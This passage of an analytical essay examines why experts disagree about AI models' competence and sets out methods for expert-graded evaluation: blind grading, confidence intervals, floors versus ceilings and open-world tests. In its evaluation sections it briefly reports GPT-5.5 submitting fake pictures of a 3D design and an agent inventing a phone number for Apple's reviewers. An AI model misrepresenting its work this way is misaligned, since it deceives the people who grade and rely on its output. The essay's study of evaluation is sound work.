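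Many programmers reject code even when it passes its tests. Morris cites a model's score of 87.6% on the SWE-bench programming test as part of the evidence that coding tools are useful. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests in one version of that benchmark. Someone who cares about passing tests and someone who has to maintain the code can accept both figures and still disagree about how competent the model is.

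These standards differ greatly in how much error they allow. Breen could accept about half a dozen slips in a transcription because none of them changed the meaning of a word. But one false step invalidates a proof, and one invented case can get a lawyer penalized. A historian and a mathematician could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a model's competence from the same error rate.

### What checking costs

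Some of these differences have a practical basis. Professions differ as much in the time and skill needed to check an answer as in the damage a missed error does.

Suppose a programmer and a lawyer use the same model and agree about how good it is. Its answers are right 70% of the time, and a right answer saves 30 minutes. Both users miss 5% of the wrong answers. When they catch one, they do the work themselves and have lost only the time they spent checking. The average gain per answer, in minutes, is

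(0.7 × 30) − checking time − (0.3 × 0.05 × loss from a missed error)

The programmer can check a small script in 3 minutes by running it, and would lose an hour to a missed error. The lawyer needs 20 minutes to look up and read the cases, and would lose 40 hours explaining and repairing a missed error.

- programmer: 21 − 3 − 0.9 = a gain of 17.1 minutes
- lawyer: 21 − 20 − 36 = a loss of 35 minutes

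The programmer recommends the model and the lawyer warns colleagues against it, although they would give the same answer if asked how often it is right. They will also disagree about progress:

| | Programmer | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Average result when the model is right 70% of the time | 17.1 minutes gained | 35 minutes lost |
| Average result when it is right 90% of the time | 23.7 minutes gained | 5 minutes lost |
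| How often it must be right to be worth using | about 18% of the time | about 93% of the time |

A new version that made a third as many mistakes would still waste the lawyer's time. She might reasonably tell a reporter that nothing had changed, while the programmer had been satisfied for years.

The lawyer's figures assume that she never makes a mistake when she works alone. If she instead gets 3% of such jobs wrong without the model, and each mistake still loses her 2,400 minutes, her own errors take an average of 72 minutes per job. With the model, she misses an error in 1.5% of jobs and makes her own mistakes in 3% of the 28.5% she has to redo. Together, these affect about 2.4% of jobs and lose her an average of 56.5 minutes per job. She saves 15.5 minutes on errors and 1 minute on working time, so she gains about 16 minutes per job. Morris's point about realistic baselines can therefore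 reverse a verdict on the same model.

The calculation also leaves out the burden on people other than the user. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers largely because its readers had to do the work of checking them. The American Historical Association's *AI Handout* (2024) tells historians to define "criteria for failure" as well as success, because a success for the user can be a failure for the public. Its example is a user who asks a model for hate speech.

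### Solving against understanding

In mathematics, experts came to agree about what the models could do and then argued about whether solving open problems was the right goal for them. On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners stated in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that language models could now solve major open problems in many areas of mathematics, but said that AI companies were harming the subject by pushing to solve such problems as a benchmark. Howlett noted in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026) that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest problems.

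The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until, after a long process, students could learn them from a textbook. Solving problems was therefore a good proxy for the primary goal, which the medallists describe as "conceptual understanding and insight". A model can now produce a solution without anyone going through that process. The medallists fear that many results, each announced in a rush, could leave mathematicians knowing that more statements are true without understanding why.

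Supervisors often give students problems to develop their skills. If a model solves one of these problems, the field gets the answer but the student learns much less.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has turned a similar view into rules. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee worried that such authors couldn't answer basic questions after a talk. For 2027, it requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the work. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. Authors may still use AI for research and writing if they disclose it.

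The rules also have a practical purpose. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and limited each author to five. The public list for STOC 2027 has 1,665 papers. A committee with that many papers to read has reasons to want a quick way to reject some, whatever its views on understanding.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, did not sign the declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but disputed that it has one primary goal. Some mathematicians value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others value problems mainly because they lead to understanding. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having people all along this spectrum, and worried that the letter told many of them, himself included, that their temperament was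 wrong.

Proofs and Prompts published two other objections in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that understanding is relative, since mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which people worked out over decades, fills thousands of pages and is too much for any one person to absorb, so mathematicians already tolerated incomplete understanding before AI. But many people understood parts of that proof, whereas a machine could produce one that nobody has understood at all.

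M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that mathematics is about understanding but pointed out that its institutions have long rewarded papers and citations instead, and that postdocs depend on their publication lists. Doğan thought it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being good at it. Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, suggested in *If math is more than proof*, a guest post on Tao's blog, that universities give academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation" much as they have for a new proof.

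The economist Joshua Gans compared the medallists' worry to the loss of chance discoveries on library shelves. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026), he recalls looking for one book and finding a more interesting one beside it. Online search largely ended that, and he says he hasn't set foot in a library for decades. The comparison suggests that a profession can lose something valuable and still not want the old method back. But it understates the medallists' concern, because readers who search online still read what they find.

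### Standards or self-interest

A less charitable reading is that these standards protect jobs. If a machine can do a profession's work, its members have an interest in saying that this work was never the essential part of what they do.

The timing gives this some support. In June 2026, the first threat on the Leiden Declaration's list was that AI produces plausible but unreliable arguments. By September, the medallists had left out that complaint and made understanding their main objection. The two documents had different authors, so individual mathematicians may not have changed their minds, but the emphasis moved from a test that models were starting to pass to one that is much harder for them. Doğan's point about publication lists also supports this, since mathematicians had long praised understanding without basing many hiring decisions on it.

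The declaration's drafters were also open about their interests. They warned that AI could disrupt hiring, funding and recognition, and that early-career mathematicians would suffer most. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) explained that he had helped write the declaration to preserve his discipline's autonomy.

But mathematicians did not invent the standard in response to AI. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) traces it to William Thurston, a Fields medallist who died in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT. Thurston thought the right question was how mathematicians advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems. Gowers had described his spectrum in an essay a quarter of a century before the letter. The positions people took also don't match their interests very well. Tao has spent years encouraging mathematicians to use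 AI, but he signed the letter. Gowers runs a research group that tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models succeeded without the group's insights and removed one of its main motivations, which he says gave him more reason to be against AI. He has had free access to OpenAI's models but says the company has never paid him.

If self-interest drove experts' verdicts, they should rate an answer lower when they know that AI wrote it. The evidence from labels is mixed. In the experiment with British legal advice, members of the public rated GPT-4o's advice 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when it was labelled, and the lawyers' advice about half a point higher. These comparisons are rough because different people took part in each version. The raters had no legal careers to protect, so a label can change judgements for reasons unrelated to professional interest,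 such as respect for qualifications.

Some graders knew they were marking a model and had a stake in the result. Caplan gave GPT-4 an A despite his bet against AI. Kristyn Beam had wanted GPT-3.5 to do badly, so any subjective part of her grading deserves more caution. The Minnesota professors graded blind, so they couldn't have deliberately favoured humans, and they still gave ChatGPT low marks. Self-interest can affect individual marks, but early models also got low marks without it.

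The experts whose jobs are most threatened should also be the most hostile to the models, but programmers don't fit this prediction well. Models took over much of their coding and probably slowed growth in the number of programmers, yet many of METR's developers refused to do paid work without AI. Programmers may gain more than they lose, at least if they still have jobs. A stronger test would show the same answers to people in one profession, then compare those whose jobs are more exposed with those whose jobs are less exposed.

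As an example from outside the professions, Morris notes that the public has been slow to accept self-driving cars even though they have better safety records than human drivers. People misunderstand the safety records, worry that the cars take drivers' jobs, and hold machines to a higher standard than humans. All three occur together, so the example can't show whether concern for jobs leads to the higher standard.

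Some experts also had a financial interest in rating the models highly. Casetext was selling a legal assistant based on GPT-4 when its staff helped to report the bar exam result, and Nguyen works for a company that builds the models he defends. The Leiden Declaration advised policymakers to beware of the industry's incentive to exaggerate. The advice was sound about incentives, but a policymaker who took it as a reason to doubt what AI could do in mathematics would have been badly surprised by the autumn.

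### When one profession disagrees with itself

Differences between professions can't explain many of the sharpest conflicts, which were between members of the same profession with largely the same training and rules. Most of the early experts also had no written rules on AI to follow. The Bar Association's opinion came out in 2024, the historians' principles in 2025 and the Leiden Declaration in 2026. When the American Historical Association surveyed its members in mid-2024, 92.6% of the 148 who replied said they would appreciate guidance on AI policies for their courses. There were older norms, such as checking a footnote, but colleagues who shared them still judged the models differently.

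Experts in the same field can have different personal standards, and Gowers's spectrum describes this variation well. This makes it harder to test whether different standards explain a disagreement, since almost any disagreement can be attributed to them after the fact. One test is whether the two sides would still disagree if each accepted all of the other's evidence.

Gowers and the medallists hold different standards, since they accept the same results and still disagree about what mathematics is for. Different standards explain only part of the conflict between Tamayo-Sarver and Kanjee's team. Much of it would remain if they exchanged data, but they also used different models and different kinds of cases. Breen and the Seshat team don't disagree about standards, since each side could accept the other's results without changing its idea of good history.

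Lawyers disagree about their profession's rule on checking AI output. A commentary in the National Law Review argues that the Bar Association should not suggest that lawyers can check specialised legal tools less carefully, or rely on past experience with a tool that keeps changing. It says lawyers should treat anything that could affect a client's rights as unverified until they have confirmed it. Both sides accept that checking should depend on the circumstances, so part of their dispute is about how reliable the tools are. The error rates researchers measured in legal research tools in 2024 supported the stricter rule, but much lower rates would strengthen the Bar Association's case.

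Historians disagree less than they appear to. The American Historical Association considers blanket bans on AI impractical and unenforceable, while the University of Chicago Department of History's *Departmental Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* bars students from using generative AI in a class by default. But the ban applies only where an instructor hasn't set a policy, and the association also wants every syllabus to include one. Both the association and the department are trying to protect the skills that students learn by doing the work themselves.

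Some apparent differences in standards are really differences in information. The historian Cameron Blevins, in *Generative AI and History in 2025*, repeatedly found that what colleagues knew about AI six or twelve months earlier was already out of date. The association's principles, for example, say that when a pattern leads a model to a false output, it "has no way to self-correct", but OpenAI had trained o1-preview, released ten months earlier, to correct itself. The principles also say that AI cannot surprise historians with new arguments. Historians could test this claim about what models can do, and a historian who disagrees with it may have the same standards as the association.

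## How to measure ability with expert judgement

Anyone measuring a model with expert judgement can turn the four explanations of the early disagreement into rules, each of which prevents a mistake that experts or their readers made between 2020 and 2024.

| Rule | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Draw the tasks from a stated population of real work | Treating results on a few chosen tasks as a verdict on a profession |
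| Record the model, date, tools and effort | Crediting or blaming AI in general for one version or one set-up |
| Have several experts grade without knowing who did the work | Missing errors, or marking up or down because of the author |
| Set the pass standard before seeing any answers | Adjusting the standard to fit the result |
| Report the floor as well as the ceiling | Assuming that a model that can do a task will do it reliably |

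The *ceiling* is the best a model can do on a kind of task. The *floor* is how well it does when it must be right every time.

### Why an exam can license a person but not a model

The *validity* of a test is how well its score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, which is strong evidence that it could answer bar exam questions but much weaker evidence that it could practise law.

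Inferring competence from an exam score is safer for people than for models because people meet the unstated assumptions that Mitchell described. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can also interview a client and remember the conversation a month later, and can lose their licence for lying to a court. We can't infer any of this about a model from its score.

Examiners also tend to leave out tasks that nearly everyone can do, but those may be the tasks on which a model is most likely to fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared how difficult people and recent models found 19 kinds of simple question. The correlation was −0.64, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly reversed. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people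 found easy. At least one model had failed each question during the test's development, so only the order of difficulty is comparable.

### Which tasks, and how many

Two evaluations from October 2025 show how much the choice of tasks matters. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and software development. OpenAI chose the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings in the largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from their own work and matched them to a government list of what each occupation does. Other professionals graded models on 220 of the tasks.

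For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, from architecture to game development. Half of the projects had taken a freelancer more than 11.5 hours.

Both tests measured how often a model's work was at least as good as a professional's. GPT-5's was on about 39% of GDPval's tasks and 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. The best scores were 47.6% on GDPval, by Claude Opus 4.1, and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, by an agent called Manus. The grading differed too, but the kind of work probably explains most of the gap. GDPval consists of self-contained office tasks with precise instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their length. The freelance projects include a lot of video, audio and 3D design. The two results don't conflict, because they cover different kinds of work, and neither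 score is the share of all professional work that AI could do.

Most people who judge a model have tried far fewer tasks. Suppose someone tries 20 and the model gets 14 right. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share of right answers, *n* is the number of tasks, and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% level of confidence. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, this gives

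(0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192 = 48% to 85%

If an expert judges 14 of a model's 20 answers to be right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 48% to 85%. Even 20 right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy of 84%. With 140 right out of 200, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%.

Two experts who use the same model on the same kind of work can reach opposite verdicts by chance. If a model's true success rate is 70%, about one tester in nine will see 11 or fewer right answers out of 20, and about one in nine will see 17 or more.

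The formula accounts only for chance. If a tester picks questions that the model seems likely to get wrong, the result will be as misleading with 200 questions as with 20. It is better to take the next 20 jobs that come up, or to list the jobs before deciding which ones the model will do, as the developers in METR's study did.

### What the model had to work with

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Better models explain some of the rise, but the testers also gave them more help. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, gives scores as of July 2026 of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. For all three, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief, and sent the work back until it found no more faults or the money ran out.

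The testers allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and up to $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text. They had to stop after 218 of the 240 projects because of American export controls. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

The 41.3% comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which specifies that the model ran at high effort. The three other models with scores in that comparison got 17.9% to 21.3%. The models and the set-up both changed between 2025 and 2026, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

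In GDPval, GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when OpenAI prompted it to turn its finished documents into images and inspect them. A useful record of a test result therefore includes the exact model, the date, the tools, the prompt, the number of attempts, the cost and any human help.

### Several graders who don't know the author

GDPval's graders worked in the same occupation as the person who supplied the task. They received the request, the background files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work. The blinding was imperfect, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. But a competitor's model got the top score, so there is little sign that the graders favoured OpenAI, which created GDPval.

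Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI recorded a 1 when a grader preferred the model's work, a 0 when the grader preferred the professional's, and ½ for a tie, and calculated

agreement = 1 − difference between the two graders' scores

Agreement of 71% between graders is modest, since graders who chose at random and never called a tie would agree 50% of the time. One professional's preference is weak evidence, so OpenAI sensibly collected nine preferences for each model on each task, from three graders for each of three attempts.

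High agreement can be misleading too. Mazeika and colleagues reported that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the AI work had failed. If each evaluator had passed a random 3% of projects, two of them would have agreed

0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94%

of the time. They weren't guessing, since they wrote down their reasons and many faults were obvious, such as an 8-second video for a client who wanted 8 minutes. But their agreement tells us little about how they would handle close calls, and Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as AI work became more complex. These evaluators also knew which piece of work was the freelancer's.

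HealthBench shows how doctors disagree even with written criteria. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, mostly synthetic, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its 48,562 grading criteria, according to *Medmarks* (2026). Physicians also judged whether particular replies met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. They treated each judgement as a sum:

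judgement = average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + everything else

Physicians' general leniency explained 2.4% of the variation in grades, the criterion 15.8% and everything else 81.8%. So differences in strictness were not the main source of disagreement, at least once the physicians had the same written criteria. The 81.8% includes both a physician's view of the particular reply and pure chance. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice, and 94% of cases had only two graders.

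Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, a problem evaluators can do something about. They disagreed in 28.0% of these cases, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. Giving graders the full context should therefore help, though this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

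Many evaluators now use a model as the grader. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval tasks and found that three small models agreed with one another as graders 72% to 77% of the time, but that doesn't show they would agree with professionals. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with professionals 66% of the time, only 5 points less than professionals agreed with one another, but it did worse on the output of OpenAI's stronger models.

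Automated judges did badly on the Remote Labor Index. After the testers adjusted them to match human evaluators on older models, the judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its design, and a judge could discover this only by opening the design file.

### A standard fixed in advance

Small decisions about scoring can turn a pass into a fail. For example, whether ChatGPT passed the third medical licensing exam depended on how its indeterminate replies were scored. Evaluators who settle these rules beforehand can't choose the ones that give the result they prefer.

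The standard itself matters even more. GDPval asks whether the model's work is at least as good as an experienced professional's. OpenAI had a second group of professionals look again at a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost:

- About half of their ratings were that GPT-5's work was acceptable but weaker.
- About 23% were that it was actually better than the professional's.
- About 29% were that it was bad or catastrophic, including 3% catastrophic.

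If that sample is typical, roughly 80% of all GPT-5's work was usable, about twice its score of 39%, and nearly 2% would have been harmful or dangerously wrong.

Experts can also reach different verdicts depending on how much credit they give for partial success. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged them by the standards staff apply to colleagues. The best two models averaged 65% on a list of requirements. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including those two, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Both "two-thirds of the way there" and "not yet good enough to hire" can be fair summaries of such results.

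Evaluators can apply a common standard without a detailed checklist. Mazeika and colleagues tried checklists and found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional quality, especially in design. For each piece of work, they instead asked three evaluators whether "a reasonable client" would accept it, and took the majority view.

### Floors and ceilings

Humanity's First Exam measures how consistently models answer easy questions. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four, where each family varies the names, order or layout of one question. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

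Kelly and colleagues put every question to each model six times. If the model was right *c* times, the chance that four attempts picked from those six were all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *c*. Six right answers give 15/15, or 100%. Five give 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's floor, the chance of 16 right answers out of 16. A single wrong answer in 24 attempts therefore cuts the floor for that family from 100% to 33%, while the ceiling, the chance of at least one right answer in 16, stays at 100%.

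| Model | Right on one try | At least one right in 16 | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, and got all 16 right for an average of 86% of families. If mistakes were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time, so the mistakes must have clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about 73% of wrong answers came from misreading pictures.

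The test includes only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary easy questions. It also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. The people who tried the original question in each family got 90.8% right, which is less than the best models scored on one try, and nobody measured how often one person would get 16 in a row right.

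A model's worst-case performance matters most when its answers are expensive to check, as they are for lawyers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models doubled their average scores on HealthBench within a year, but their worst-case performance was still about a third lower.

### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers think large sets of short tasks miss too much. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that benchmark tasks must be precise enough for a computer to check. Developers can then train models to do exactly that kind of task, so scores can exaggerate ability. Scores can also understate ability when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a website's CAPTCHA.

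Their alternative is to give an agent one long job in the real world, let people help with incidental obstacles, and study the record of what it did. In their first test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to publish a simple iPhone app. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent lost track of a password it had been given, so a person had to step in, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The app's sound switch doesn't work. The test cost about $1,000, including $25 to build and submit the app. The agent spent most of the rest checking whether Apple had replied.

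This is good evidence that an agent could, at its best, do nearly the whole job unaided, which was useful to Apple as a warning about spam. The result gives almost no information about how often an agent would succeed, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that a sample of one can't be used to rank models.

Open-world tests can also lead to the same disagreements. An Anthropic researcher had Claude build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, for about $20,000. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system, but users complained that it failed on the simplest program beginners write. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about such projects because the people running them hadn't said what they were measuring. The compiler was impressive as evidence that agents can work productively for a long time, but much less so as software for other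 people to use.

Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors (2026) made similar complaints about Google's announcement that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. The prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google didn't report how many attempts it had made, what it counted as human help, or whether the agents had copied existing code, and it didn't release the code or the logs. It did publish the cost, which many such reports leave out.

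### Cost, leaks and age

Careful grading takes a lot of professional time. GDPval used nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 for each model, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Grading its seven models took around 14,000 hours. Mazeika's evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge projects that had taken freelancers an average of 28.9 hours. That was long enough to spot an empty file, but it may be too short to catch a subtle mistake in work that looks finished.

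Models may also see the questions in training. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private, and Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private. But outsiders then can't re-examine the questions and marks as Martínez did for the bar exam. OpenAI published GDPval's 220 graded tasks, so outsiders can check them, but later models may have trained on them.

Results also go out of date quickly. Mazeika and colleagues were right in October 2025 that AI agents failed at nearly all the projects in their test, but 13 months later the best model succeeded at two-fifths of them. This is a reason to put a date on every result and repeat the same test on new models, rather than go back to quick impressions, which go out of date just as fast.

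One expert's close reading can reveal things that a large test misses. Tamayo-Sarver's account of the ectopic pregnancy showed that a model can miss a diagnosis that depends on a question nobody asked. Knuth's account of Claude's 31 explorations describes how a model reached a result, which a percentage score can't do. A single case can prove that a fault exists or that a feat is possible, and a sample of ordinary tasks can then show how common it is. Evaluators need both. The early disputes often arose because people treated a single case as evidence of how often models succeeded or failed.

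### An experiment to separate the causes

Even a good evaluation of models leaves open why experts disagree about them. To find out, researchers could show the same work to many experts and vary one thing at a time:

1. Draw 20 tasks from the ordinary work of each of the five professions, half routine and half specialised. This gives 100 tasks.
2. Get three versions of each: one from a free chatbot with a single try, one from the best available model with tools and several tries, and one from an experienced professional. This gives 300 pieces of work.
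3. Have a separate panel, with as much time as it needs, list the errors in every piece.
4. Have four people from the relevant profession and two from other professions grade each piece. At random, label it as AI work, label it as a professional's work, or leave it unlabelled. Some labels will be false, so the graders must learn this afterwards.
5. Ask each grader to list the errors they see and say whether the piece passes by their own standard.
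6. Show them the panel's list and ask again.
7. Assign each grader one of two standards, "usable as a draft" or "ready to sign", and ask a third time.
8. A few weeks later, have the graders judge some pieces afresh.

Each comparison isolates one possible cause:

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Different tasks | Routine and specialised tasks, with the same model and graders |
| Different models and effort | The free chatbot and the best set-up, on the same task |
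| Unseen errors | The same grader before and after reading the panel's list |
| Different standards | Graders who have read the same list, across professions and under the two assigned standards |
| Bias for or against AI | The same piece under different labels |
| Chance | The same grader's first and later verdicts |

Suppose that 30 of 100 pairs of graders disagree about whether a piece passes. If 12 pairs still disagree after reading the panel's list of errors, then errors the graders had missed account for about 18 of the disagreements. If 5 pairs still disagree when both graders apply the same assigned standard, different standards account for about 7 more. If graders also contradict their own earlier verdicts about 5 times in 100, the last 5 disagreements are probably due to chance.

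The experiment needs 1,800 gradings, fewer than OpenAI collected for a single model on GDPval, though each would take longer and the panel would add to the cost. Twenty tasks per profession would be enough to compare graders, because everyone would be judging the same work, but too few to establish how good a model is at history or law.

The HealthBench results suggest that general strictness would matter little within a profession. They don't show how much professions differ, because all the graders were physicians.

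In 2023 the experts chose their own tasks, so testing only random tasks would leave out part of what happened. The researchers could also ask each expert to submit five tasks before the experiment starts, run the same models on them, and have the other graders mark the answers blind. If scores vary much more between the experts' sets than between random sets of five, the experts' choice of tasks was causing part of the disagreement.
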